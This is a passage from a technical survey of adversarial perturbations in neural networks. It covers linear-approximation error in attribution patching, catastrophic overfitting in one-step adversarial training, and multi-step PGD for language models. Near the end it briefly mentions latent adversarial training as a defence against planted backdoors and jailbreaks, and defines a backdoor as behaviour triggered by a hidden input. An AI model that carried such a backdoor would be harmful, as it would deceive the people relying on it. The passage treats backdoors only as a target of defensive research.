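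Cancellation is probably a smaller problem for adversarial perturbations than for patching, because a gradient step moves furthest along coordinates with large gradients, where the paths mostly reinforce each other.

### Measurements from attribution patching

The best measurements of the linear approximation's error come from interpretability research, which studies how a model's internal parts produce its output. In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on two prompts, replaces one internal state from the first run with the corresponding state from the second, and records how the output changes. Each replacement needs its own forward pass. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations for one 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

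Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, estimates all these effects from one gradient, g. If δ is the difference between the two states, the estimate is g·δ, the same linear approximation that underlies the fast gradient method. Syed, Rager and Conmy found that attribution patching could outperform an automated search based on exact patching. Kramár and colleagues recommend using it as a first filter, then checking the largest estimates with exact patching.

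Zhang and Wang compared the estimates with exact patching in five families of models, from 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They used three tasks:

- **Names:** the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the second prompt swaps the names.
- **Years:** the model completes a sentence about a war that began in a given year of the 1700s, and has to choose a later year for its end.
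- **Facts:** the model completes a factual statement.

For years and facts, the second prompt has a random token in the third position. The output measure is the log-probability of the correct next token, which is the negative of that token's loss. Each layer has several attention units, called heads, that run in parallel. The main error figure is the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, divided by the range of true effects.

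Across 14 combinations of model and task, this error ranged from 7% to 69%. The lowest error was for Gemma-2-2B on the years task, which the paper describes as incompatible with that model's tokenizer. The next lowest was 15%. The facts task had the largest errors, from 42% to 69%.

The type of state matters as much as the task. The following figures are medians over all the parts tested, not just the most important ones:

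| State replaced | GPT-2 | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Output of one attention head | 5.1% | 4.1% |
| One neuron, before its activation function | 32.8% | 35.2% |
| Whole residual-stream vector at a token | 42.1% | 45.4% |

The last row is the most relevant, since most recent work on language models perturbs the residual stream. The error is larger there, probably because the difference between two residual-stream vectors combines the changes from all earlier layers, making the displacement longer than for a single head.

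The models also differ in how the error depends on depth. In GPT-2, the estimated c fell steadily from 0.065 at the first layer to 0.0001 at the last, as expected if every downstream layer adds curvature. In Gemma-2-2B, the estimates for individual layers stayed between about 0.0001 and 0.0009, with no clear trend.

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, found an even sharper difference between two models that control robots from images and written instructions. The correlation between the linear estimates and the exact effects was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but 0.089, no better than chance, in π0.5. The estimates for π0.5 were worst in the early layers. When the altered instruction reversed a direction such as "left", the estimates were near zero or slightly positive at several layers where the true effect was clearly negative. Depth alone cannot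 explain the difference, since the part of GR00T N1.7 that generates actions has 32 layers.

### Where the curvature comes from

Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error to the downstream network rather than to the neuron or head itself. For neurons, they compared the curvature of the model's output with that of the neuron's own activation function. The output's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimates with the activation function's curvature alone gave errors above 750%, far worse than no correction.

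This comparison probably understates the local contribution. By the chain rule, a layer's own curvature enters the error multiplied by gⱼ, the gradient from that layer to the loss. The paper's formula for the local correction omits this factor, so a mismatch in scale is expected.

The paper's results for neurons support this doubt. Replacing a neuron's value just before its activation function has the same true effect as replacing it just after, yet in Pythia-2.8B the approximation's median error was 35% before the function and 6% after it. Most of the error for neurons therefore seems to come from linearising the activation function. Zhang and Wang's explanation is more convincing for residual-stream vectors, which pass through no single activation function.

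*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) gives a GPT-2 example in which four components accounted for 80% of the total error. Errors on the same prompt often had the same sign, and a component's error on one prompt tended to recur on others. Averaging over many prompts therefore does not remove the error, but a few exact measurements can reduce it. On Gemma-2-9B, measuring a small sample exactly and shifting the remaining estimates by the sample's median error gave errors 17% to 26% lower than using the same computing time for exact measurements alone.

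### Correcting the estimate

The second-order term ½δᵀHδ takes little compute because it does not require the whole Hessian. One backward pass gives the gradient g. Differentiating the single number g·δ with respect to the hidden state then gives the Hessian-vector product Hδ, and its dot product with δ gives the curvature along the perturbation. Zhang and Wang add half of this curvature to the linear estimate. With this correction, the calculation takes about 2.8 times as long as attribution patching alone.

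Only the cubic remainder is left, and it can be large for long displacements. A second version divides the path into K equal steps and computes a new gradient and curvature at the start of each. This reduces the upper bound on the remainder by a factor of K², so five steps reduce the bound to 1/25 of its original value. The table shows the error on the names task.

| Model | Layers | Linear estimate | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
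|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12 | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 16.5% | 9.1% | 6.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 14.8% | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |

The linear approximation's error does not rise with the number of layers. If these models amplified deviations as the toy network does, the 32-layer model should have had a far larger error than the 12-layer one. The comparison is rough because the models also differ in size, training and the length of the displacements.

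In Pythia-410M, the one-step correction more than doubled the error. The earlier attention weight example shows how this can happen. When s rises from −2 to 4, the weight increases by 0.86, while the linear estimate is 0.63. The curve bends upward at s = −2, so the second-order term adds 1.44, bringing the estimate to 2.07. This is too high because the curve later flattens and the weight can't exceed 1. Using five steps accounts for the changing curvature and gives 0.88.

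The one-step correction can matter for individual findings. One attention head in GPT-2 that detects repeated names has a true effect of 0.77 on the names task, the seventh largest of 144 heads. The linear estimate put its effect at 0.17 and ranked it 27th. The correction raised the estimate to 0.40 and the head's rank to 12th.

On the facts task, however, even five steps left errors of 32% to 64%. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along the path, did no better with ten steps. It must converge to the true effect with enough steps, so either the output changes sharply within a small part of the path, or something other than curvature contributes to the measured error on this task.

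Taking the gradient at the midpoint of the path is a simpler correction. To first order, the gradient at h + δ/2 is g + ½Hδ, and its dot product with δ is g·δ + ½δᵀHδ, so one ordinary backward pass from the midpoint includes the second-order term. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, use midpoint gradients for this reason when they estimate the effect of replacing a whole state. For the saturated weight that rises from 0.0025 to 0.5, the midpoint estimate is 0.27, which is still too low but much closer than 0.015 or 0.059.

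A related check can warn that an estimate is unreliable. Zhang and Wang divide the size of the second-order term by the size of the linear estimate. For an ℓ2 gradient step, the result is

ε|uᵀHu| / (2‖g‖₂),

which equals 0.2 in the example with a gradient of length 5 and a curvature of 20. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but 64% of the estimates it flagged were not that far off. The check does give a warning for saturated attention. At s = −6 and a rise of 6, the ratio is about 3, although the correction itself is far too small.

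### From patching to adversarial perturbations

Zhang and Wang measured the error for displacements between real inputs. An adversarial perturbation is usually shorter and points in a different direction, so their percentages do not directly apply to it.

The linear approximation's relative error should be smaller for shorter perturbations. In Pythia-410M, the second-order correction cut the residual-stream error from 45% to 14%, so most of the error was second-order. Relative to the linear estimate, the second-order term shrinks in proportion to the perturbation's length, so a perturbation one tenth as long in the same direction would have an error of around 4%. A perturbation limited to a tenth of the hidden state's length rotates the state far less than even a typo does, so an error of a few percent seems plausible at that size.

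The direction of the perturbation makes this less certain. A gradient step has a larger linear term than a real displacement of the same length, so its relative error is lower if the curvature is the same. But the curvature may well be higher too, as *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* suggests for image classifiers. An attack on a whole sentence also moves many tokens at once, which adds second-order terms for every pair of tokens. Patching one state at a time leaves these terms out.

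Tanyel and Ayvaz provide some evidence on directions chosen for their effect. They study methods that learn which part of a state to copy from one run to another. To first order, the effects of a displacement's perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole when the other parts change the output in the opposite direction.

For example, suppose the real displacement is (1, 0) and the gradient is (1, 1). Copying the whole displacement changes the output by 1. Copying only its component along a learned direction halfway between the displacement and the gradient changes the output by 1.207, and copying the perpendicular remainder changes it by −0.207. The first component also moves the second coordinate by 0.354, although the real inputs do not differ in that coordinate.

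On the CausalGym benchmark, one method that trains for a large effect scores a median of two to three times as high as copying the whole state. Most of the excess passes through changes in attention. An adversarial perturbation is also chosen to have the largest effect, so it may rely on attention more than a natural displacement does. The linear estimate can be furthest off where attention is saturated, so the error for adversarial perturbations could be larger than their small size suggests.

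### Why random networks are nearly linear

Theoretical work gives a more favourable picture of the linear approximation. Several theorems confirm Goodfellow and colleagues' near-linearity argument for networks with random weights.

*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) proves that gradient descent with small steps finds adversarial examples for most inputs to random networks whose layers get narrower and whose activation function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The required perturbation is about 1/√d of the input's Euclidean length, where d is the number of input coordinates.

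Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, showed that one step is enough for a network with one hidden layer. Their network computes

f(x) = (1/√k) Σ aᵢ ψ(wᵢ·x),

where the sum runs over k hidden units, ψ is the activation function, the weights wᵢ are random, and each aᵢ is 1 or −1 at random. The sign of f(x) is the network's decision.

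For an input of length √d and a smooth ψ, with high probability the output f(x) has size about 1, the gradient has length about 1, and the curvature in any direction is at most about 1/√d, apart from logarithmic factors. A gradient step of constant length can therefore reverse the decision, while the second-order term becomes negligible as d grows. With d = 10,000, a step of length 2 is 2% of the input's length. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it changes the output by about 2, and the second-order term is about 0.02.

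The curvature is small because the hidden units bend the output in random directions, and these bends mostly cancel. In the toy network, by contrast, every layer bends the output in the same direction.

For smooth activation functions, the theorem only requires the number of hidden units to exceed a modest minimum and grow more slowly than exponentially with d. For ReLU, the proof requires between about d(log d)² and about exp(d^0.24) hidden units. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the result to other activation functions.

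Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, proved that one gradient step also finds adversarial examples in deeper random ReLU networks. The result holds if the number of layers stays fixed as the widths grow and the narrowest layer's width is at least a certain power of the logarithm of the widest layer's width. Both this power and the size of the perturbation increase with depth.

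A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient changes only when a unit switches on or off. Bartlett and colleagues write the change in the gradient as a sum over layers. Each term combines the input's effect on a layer, the units that switch there, and that layer's effect on the output, much as in the chain-rule formula for smooth networks. They prove that this sum is small compared with the gradient in wide random networks.

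No real network is wide enough to satisfy the proof's explicit conditions. They require the smallest width to be at least (Cℓ log D)^(240ℓ), where ℓ is the number of hidden layers, D is the largest width and C is a constant. With one hidden layer, equal widths and C = 1, that means a width of roughly 10⁷⁸⁰. The true threshold is evidently much lower, since in experiments by Bubeck and colleagues, a step along the gradient reversed the decision for every sampled input once a network with one hidden layer had more than about 50 inputs and 50 hidden units. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way, but needed to be larger.

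Extreme depth has the opposite effect to the one in the toy network. Bartlett and colleagues show that if a random ReLU network has at least d³ layers, and the layers are wide enough but not exponentially wide, it is likely to give nearly the same output for every input of a given length. The layers map different inputs closer together, so no small perturbation can reverse the decision.

These theorems are about whether a gradient step succeeds, not whether it is the worst perturbation of a given size. They also leave out attention, normalisation and residual connections. Most importantly, they assume random weights, and Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay as close to linear. The errors in trained transformers suggest that these networks often stay nearly linear over small displacements but not large ones, and that training on one-step perturbations can destroy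 this near-linearity altogether.

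## What happens when models are trained on one-step perturbations

When a trained model's weights are fixed, researchers can simply measure the error of the linear approximation. Adversarial training changes the weights, and some of these changes lower the training loss as real robustness would, but only by making the one-step attack fail. In image classifiers, this can remove nearly all robustness within one epoch (one pass through the training data). Wong, Rice and Kolter named this failure catastrophic overfitting in 2020.

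### How the model evades the attack

Each training update lowers the loss at a single perturbed point, h + δ, at the end of a full gradient step. If the loss is linear within the budget, its value there is L(h) + ε‖g‖′, and the model can lower it only by fitting the example better or by shrinking its gradient. If the loss is curved, the model can also lower that value with a loss that rises close to h and falls again before the step ends.

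Suppose that the loss at a distance t along the step is

L(t) = 0.2 + 40t − 400t²,

and that ε = 0.1. The linear approximation predicts a loss of 4.2 at the end of the step, but the actual loss is 0.2, the same as with no perturbation. The training update has almost nothing to correct. Halfway along the step, however, the loss is 1.2, and the probability of the correct answer has dropped from 0.82 to 0.30. PGD would find this point because it takes smaller steps and computes a new gradient after each one. Park and Lee describe a similar case, a collapsed image classifier with a fairly low loss at the full step that was still vulnerable to smaller perturbations.

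*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports a collapse in ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10 with FGSM. Each pixel could change by up to 8 of its 255 brightness levels (ε = 8/255). Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never exceeded the loss under FGSM by more than 5%, so the single step was nearly as strong an attack as PGD. Checking the quality of the single step early in training therefore does not show whether it will remain a strong attack in later epochs.

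Catastrophic overfitting differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises its training data, because accuracy under FGSM also rises on test images. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) therefore calls it overfitting to a weak attack, and reports the same failure with a second one-step attack.

Robust accuracy can collapse in less than an epoch. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a ResNet-18's weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. In finer measurements, the FGSM and PGD directions began to diverge 200 to 300 batches before the fall. A weak test can miss the failure. Under three-step PGD, the collapsed model's accuracy was 86%.

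### Gradient alignment

Andriushchenko and Flammarion link the collapse to a loss of local linearity, which they measure by gradient alignment:

E[cos(∇L(x), ∇L(x + η))].

Here η is random noise drawn uniformly from the allowed region, cos is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, and E is the average over examples and noise. If the gradient is (3, −4) at x and (4, −3) at the nearby point, the cosine is 0.96. If the second gradient is (4, 3), the cosine is 0, and a step along the first gradient has no first-order effect on the loss at the second point. The same definition works for a hidden state, with h in place of x.

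If the gradient is constant throughout the region, alignment is 1 and FGSM finds the exact worst case. In the ResNet-18 run, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 during the epoch when the collapse occurred.

Alignment is high at the start of training because the weights are random. It was 0.85 in the untrained ResNet-18, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion prove that it is at least 0.5 in a sufficiently wide network with one convolutional layer. This agrees with the theorems on random networks and explains why one-step training usually works at first.

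They then reproduced the collapse in a network small enough to inspect, with one convolutional layer and four filters. A filter is a small set of weights that the network applies to each patch of the image. After the collapse, one filter had become an edge detector, which strongly amplifies fine noise. On a clean image, most of this filter's outputs were negative, so the ReLU function set them to zero. A little random noise pushed nearly half of them above zero. Each output that became positive added its own large weights to the gradient, and this changed the gradient's direction.

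Setting this one filter to zero raised alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, about its level before the collapse. In deep networks, Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not identify particular filters responsible.

To prevent collapse, GradAlign adds a penalty proportional to one minus the alignment. This worked even at ε = 32/255, but training took about three times as long as with FGSM alone because the update has to differentiate through a gradient.

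Shorter steps also help, and they take less computation. Wong and colleagues had recommended starting FGSM from a random point in the allowed region because they thought this made the training examples more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it raised the largest workable budget only from 6/255 to 9/255. They also showed that variety was unnecessary, since PGD training worked just as well when every pixel had to change by exactly the maximum (50.64% accuracy under attack, against 50.48% without that requirement).

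The random start seems to help because it shortens the perturbation, by about an eighth at the recommended settings. Ordinary FGSM reached 45.35% with a step of 7/255, close to the 45.60% reached with the random start. With the full step of 8/255 it reached only 36.35%, even though all three runs were stopped before any collapse. A slightly shorter perturbation can make this much difference because the second-order error grows with the square of the length. But a model trained on shorter steps may not resist perturbations of the full allowed length.

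In *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, Li and Yu (2022) found that the error of the linear approximation, the Taylor remainder after the linear term, jumped at the moment of collapse, and they added a penalty on that error. With the penalty, one-step training reached 49.6% accuracy under 50-step PGD, compared with 49.0% for TRADES, a method that trains on ten-step perturbations. An epoch took 1.5 minutes, compared with 13.2 for TRADES. Under AutoAttack, a standard suite of stronger attacks, TRADES did better, with 46.4% accuracy compared with 44.3%.

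### Whether lost linearity is the cause

The success of these penalties suggests that keeping the loss nearly linear is enough to prevent the collapse, but not that every model with a nonlinear loss will collapse. In *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting*, Sivashankar and Selvam (2022) trained a five-layer network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at ε = 16/255. Its accuracy under PGD kept rising after alignment had fallen considerably. Accuracy later declined, then recovered while alignment was still close to zero. With GradAlign, accuracy did not decline.

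They conclude that high local linearity may be sufficient for robustness but is not necessary. The evidence is thin. The paper is two pages long and covers one small network, which was tested on 1,000 images and performed well below larger networks. Still, the result shows that robustness and alignment don't always fall together, so low alignment is better treated as a reason to run a stronger attack than as proof that robustness has collapsed.

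Other explanations concern why the model's loss becomes nonlinear. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, triggered the collapse by adding features to the images that help with classification but are not enough for robust classification. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) found that examples with large gradients were more likely to cause the collapse, and gives those examples smaller steps. *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2023) connects the collapse to "self-fitting", in which the network learns from information that it has itself put into the perturbation. These accounts are compatible, because features in the data could lead the model to make its loss nonlinear, and a few sensitive filters could be how it does so.

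Pan instead asks why further training does not restore robustness. He compared the collapsed weights with a running average of the weights from earlier in training, which was still robust. Along the straight line from the average to the collapsed weights, the training loss varied by at most 7.5%, while accuracy under PGD fell by 69% to 77% in relative terms. Pan concludes that minimizing the training loss does almost nothing to move the weights back toward robustness.

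The loss may be less flat than this suggests, because Pan trained with strong label smoothing, which sets the target probability of the correct class well below 1. With ten classes, the loss then cannot fall below about 1.4, and uniform guessing gives 2.3, so 7.5% is a sizeable part of the usable range.

Pan also uses the running average to recover from collapse, resetting the weights to it whenever accuracy under PGD on a validation set falls more than 8 points below its best value. Combined with a loss that keeps predictions on clean and perturbed inputs close together, this gave 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. A multi-step method with averaged weights scored 50.49% and took roughly twice as long to train. Two of four runs collapsed without the reset and none of four with it, though Pan calculates that zero collapses in four runs is consistent with a true collapse rate as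 high as 53%. The reset did not fix plain FGSM training, where the running average eventually collapses too.

Taking more gradient steps reduces the risk of collapse but doesn't eliminate it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw two-step PGD training collapse at larger perturbation budgets, and *SORA* (2026) describes the problem as more common in single-step training but not exclusive to it.

### One-step training on hidden layers

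All the attacks so far perturb the input image. *Regularizing deep networks using efficient layerwise adversarial training* (Sankaranarayanan et al.) instead perturbs hidden layers, using the gradients left over from the previous batch. The main aim of the method was higher accuracy on ordinary images. Each stored gradient usually comes from an image of a different class, so it tends to push the current image's hidden state toward a wrong class. Accuracy rose from 91.53% to 94.1% for a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, and from 56.1% to 59.2% for AlexNet, an older classifier, on the much larger ImageNet dataset.

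The method did less for robustness. The table shows a separate CIFAR-10 comparison in which the test attack is FGSM on the image with ε = 0.1.

| Training | Unaltered images | FGSM, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4% | 34.7% |
| FGSM on the input | 88.7% | 77.1% |
| Current gradients at hidden layers | 90.9% | 69.9% |
| Previous batch's gradients at hidden layers | 91.2% | 68.4% |

Reusing old gradients worked almost as well as computing new ones. But a one-step test cannot detect catastrophic overfitting, because accuracy under FGSM goes up when a model collapses. These figures therefore do not show whether any of the models could withstand PGD.

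Park and Lee designed their method to prevent the collapse and tested it with stronger attacks. The method takes an FGSM step at the input and at two hidden layers, using gradients from the same backward pass. It then runs the model again, adding each perturbation at its layer, and updates the weights to lower the loss from this second run.

The resulting penalty on the ℓ1 norm of each layer's gradient shrinks the hidden gradients as well as the input gradient. Park and Lee argue that smaller gradients also make the loss more linear. They approximate the Hessian at a layer by ggᵀ, where g is that layer's gradient, so the second-order term δᵀHδ becomes (g·δ)². This term is at most ‖δ‖₂²‖g‖₂², a bound that shrinks with the gradient.

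The derivation approximates the curvature with (g·δ)², which is never negative, but FGSM can miss damage only if the loss bends downward along the step. In the earlier example, g is 40 and the second derivative is −800, but the approximation gives +1,600. Because the derivation rules out downward curvature, the kind that matters most here, the experiments are better evidence for the method than the derivation is.

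Park and Lee trained a Wide ResNet, a broader version of ResNet, on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of ε = 8/255 for the image and for each hidden layer. Their PGD test takes 50 steps from each of ten random starting points.

| Training | Unaltered images | PGD | AutoAttack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM on the input | 87.42% | 0.01% | 0.00% | 100 |
| FGSM from a random start | 90.76% | 3.90% | 0.44% | 100 |
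| Park and Lee's method | 85.91% | 47.06% | 44.62% | 105 |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 82.88% | 48.90% | 46.22% | 298 |
| Seven-step PGD | 84.86% | 51.63% | 48.65% | 383 |

The method took about 4% more time than FGSM training and recovered most of the robustness that PGD training gives. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy under PGD attack was 26.26%, compared with 29.58% for seven-step PGD training and 0% for FGSM training.

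The result depends heavily on which layers are perturbed. The main version perturbs the input and the ends of the first two blocks of layers. Perturbing the input and only the last two blocks gave 0% accuracy under PGD, while perturbing all four blocks gave 47.3% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 81.41%. Park and Lee conjecture that linearity has to be restored mainly in the parts of the network that run from an early layer to the output, since these include all the later layers. A penalty on late gradients does not prevent the early layers from making the loss nonlinear.

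Every attack in these tests starts from the image, so a model trained on hidden-state perturbations could learn to evade the one-step attack at a hidden layer without the results showing it. Running PGD at the same hidden layer with the same budget would test for this directly.

### What is known about text models

The evidence for catastrophic overfitting comes from image classifiers, mostly small ones. No published work appears to test for it directly in a text model, including work from 2025 and 2026. Recent language-model work often uses more than one step, so it doesn't test whether one-step training causes the problem. For example, the latent adversarial training in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses 16 steps.

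Yang, Liu and He (2024) came closest to testing this in *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks*. They trained BERT on one-step ℓ2 perturbations of its word embeddings, initializing each one in the direction of the same example's perturbation from the previous epoch. The table gives accuracy under TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with synonyms.

| Training | Film reviews (IMDB) | News topics (AG News) | Question answering (QNLI) |
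|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.5% | 20.5% | 5.3% |
| Five-step PGD, 10 epochs | 26.3% | 37.2% | 28.1% |
| One step, 30 epochs | 70.8% | 62.3% | 48.3% |

Each five-step update takes six backward passes and each one-step update takes two, but the totals are equal because one-step training runs for more epochs. Yang and colleagues say that one step suffices because one-step and multi-step perturbations had the same sign in over 90% of coordinates. If the perturbations are so similar, though, the large gains of one-step training over PGD must come from something else. They may come from the extra epochs or from differences in settings, since the PGD figures are from an earlier paper.

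Robustness does not appear to collapse in these results. It fell slightly on the film reviews after 30 epochs and was still rising slowly on the other two datasets. The models also resisted GBDA, an attack that uses many gradient steps to search for adversarial text, with 46.8% accuracy on the film reviews compared with 0.4% after ordinary training.

However, Yang and colleagues measured the 90% agreement only on models with ordinary or PGD training. In image classifiers, one-step training destroys the agreement, so it most needs to be measured on models trained with one step. Resistance to word changes is also an indirect test of resistance to embedding perturbations. According to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), researchers have attributed the limited success of embedding-space training to perturbations that do not resemble real attacks on text.

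### Whether the gradient is worth its cost

Many people train sequence models on perturbations to improve output on ordinary text. Random changes might do this as well as worst-case perturbations. Takase and Kiyono compared their adversarial perturbations of the encoder and decoder embeddings with two simpler methods, word dropout and random replacement. Word dropout replaces a random 10% of embeddings with zeros. Random replacement swaps some tokens for others, chosen either uniformly from the vocabulary or with a preference for tokens with similar embeddings.

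The table shows English-to-German translation scores (BLEU), averaged over seven test sets. For the simpler methods, it shows the best result from applying them to the encoder, the decoder or both. Speeds are relative to the smaller transformer without perturbations.

| Perturbation | Smaller model | Speed | Larger model | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.59 | 1.00 | 26.88 | 0.60 |
| Word dropout | 26.67 | 1.00 | 27.52 | 0.60 |
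| Uniform replacement | 26.61 | 0.99 | 27.57 | 0.60 |
| Similar-token replacement | 26.66 | 0.95 | 27.37 | 0.55 |
| Adversarial | 26.72 | 0.44 | 27.34 | 0.20 |

In the smaller model, the differences are too small to matter. In the larger one, word dropout and uniform replacement outperform adversarial perturbation and train three times as fast. The order is the same when 20 million machine-translated sentence pairs are added, with scores of 29.78 for word dropout, 29.43 for adversarial perturbation and 29.02 for training with neither.

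Adversarial training helped most when data was scarce. With 160,000 German-to-English sentence pairs, it scored 36.09, compared with 35.64 for word dropout and 35.22 for ordinary training. Takase and Kiyono then trained the simple methods for twice as many updates, which took about as long as adversarial training. Word dropout reached 36.06, and word dropout combined with similar-token replacement reached 36.22.

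Adversarial training did not make the translations much more robust to noise either. When Takase and Kiyono replaced 10% of the source words at random, the larger model's score fell to 17.80 after ordinary training and 18.08 after adversarial training. It was 23.13 after training with similar-token replacement. Training with uniform replacement resembles the test noise more closely but gave a score of only 18.93, so resemblance to that noise cannot explain the advantage of similar-token replacement.

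Perturbing deeper states instead of embeddings would slow training less, so the comparison could have a different result for those states. But in Kitada and Iyatomi's experiments on attention scores, random noise also accounted for most of the gain in accuracy.

R3F, a fine-tuning method that Aghajanyan and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds random noise to the embeddings instead of a perturbation computed from the adversarial gradient. It penalises the resulting change in the model's predictions, measured by KL divergence in both directions. This is close to virtual adversarial training without the power iteration, so it avoids the backward pass that finds the direction that changes the predictions most. That pass can still help on other tasks, as it did in the image experiments by Miyato and colleagues.

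## Several gradient steps, and their use in large language models

A single gradient describes the loss only near the point where it is computed. Projected gradient descent (PGD) computes a new gradient after each small step, so it can change direction as the slope of the loss changes. In 2017, Madry and colleagues made PGD the usual inner step of adversarial training for image classifiers. Most of the recent work that trains large language models on perturbed hidden states also uses PGD.

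### From one step to several

To perturb a hidden state with an ℓ2 budget of ε, PGD takes the following steps:

1. Run the model on the input as far as the chosen layer, and store the hidden state h.
2. Pick a random starting perturbation δ inside the allowed region.
3. Run the downstream network from h + δ, and backpropagate from the loss to δ to get the gradient g.
4. Add αg/‖g‖₂ to δ, where α is the step size.
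5. If δ is now longer than ε, multiply it by ε/‖δ‖₂. This projection gives the nearest allowed perturbation.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until δ has taken K steps.

Training then updates the weights to lower the loss at h + δ, treating δ as a constant.

When the limit applies to each coordinate separately (the ℓ∞ norm), step 4 adds α sign(g), and step 5 sets any coordinate above ε to ε and any coordinate below −ε to −ε. For example, if δ = (0.9, 0.8) and ε = 1, the ℓ2 projection shrinks δ to about (0.75, 0.66), while the ℓ∞ projection does not change it. PGD is the same as the fast gradient method when it starts at zero and takes one step with α = ε.

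The step size determines how much of the budget PGD can use. In their standard version of latent adversarial training (LAT), He and colleagues take eight steps of ε/5. These add up to 1.6ε, so δ can reach the boundary and then move along it to a better point.

Suppose that the hidden state has a single coordinate, that the loss is L(δ) = sin 3δ, and that |δ| can be at most 1. The slope at zero is 3, so the linear approximation predicts that a full step will raise the loss by 3. The actual rise is sin 3 ≈ 0.14. PGD with steps of 0.25, started at zero, does much better:

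| Step | δ | Loss | Slope at δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.682 | 2.20 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.997 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.778 | −1.88 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.997 | 0.21 |

The true maximum is 1, at δ ≈ 0.52. From the second step on, δ jumps back and forth across this point, so keeping the best point found so far or shrinking the steps over time helps. The Hessian-vector correction would not have detected that the full step fails, because the second derivative of sin 3δ is zero at δ = 0.

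A single step of 0.5 would also have reached 0.997, so some of PGD's advantage comes from finding a good step length. One can test several lengths along the first gradient using only forward passes. With thousands of coordinates, the best direction also changes along the way, and following it requires new gradients.

### What PGD can miss

PGD climbs to a nearby peak, which may not be the highest one. In the same example, the loss has a negative slope at δ = −0.6, so PGD started there moves left until it reaches the boundary at δ = −1. The loss at that boundary is −0.14, lower than with no perturbation. About 24% of the allowed starting points end there. The chance that five independent random starts all do so is less than one in a thousand, so careful tests repeat PGD from several starting points.

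A hidden state has far too many coordinates for restarts to cover the region, so a failed PGD search does not prove that the model is safe, although finding a perturbation does prove that the model can fail within the budget.

Reusing old perturbations saves computation but can add to the problem. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses a related method to maximise a reconstruction loss in a language model. In training, its adversary takes three steps per batch, continuing from where it stopped on the previous one. The paper warns that this adversary might get stuck at a local extremum during training, making its loss useless. For evaluation, the adversary therefore starts over on every batch and takes more steps.

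### More steps in fine-tuning text models

The early multi-step methods for language models perturbed word embeddings. In 2019, Zhu and colleagues introduced FreeLB and Jiang and colleagues introduced SMART, both mainly to make fine-tuned models more accurate on ordinary text. In FreeLB, each backward pass gives gradients for both the weights and the perturbation. The method averages the weight gradients from all K steps before updating the model, so the model also learns from the weaker perturbations from earlier steps. SMART penalises changes in the model's predictions under perturbation, much as virtual adversarial training does, and also discourages large changes to the model between updates.

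Li and Qiu report FreeLB's gain on the RTE task relative to training without perturbations, so it does not show what the extra steps contributed.

*Moment-based Adversarial Training for Embodied Language Comprehension* (2022) varied the number of steps. It trained an agent to carry out written instructions, and perturbed the vectors for the instruction, its subgoals and the state of the environment. Taking 7 steps gave a higher success rate in unfamiliar environments than taking 3, 5, 9 or 11, on both the validation and test sets. More steps should find stronger perturbations, so this suggests that the strongest perturbation is not always the best one to train on. However, the model was small, the task was unusual, and the experiment did not test one-step perturbations.

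### Training for unforeseen failures

Casper and colleagues used PGD on hidden states to prepare models for failures that their developers had not anticipated, such as backdoors and new kinds of attack. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants through the training data and that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger.

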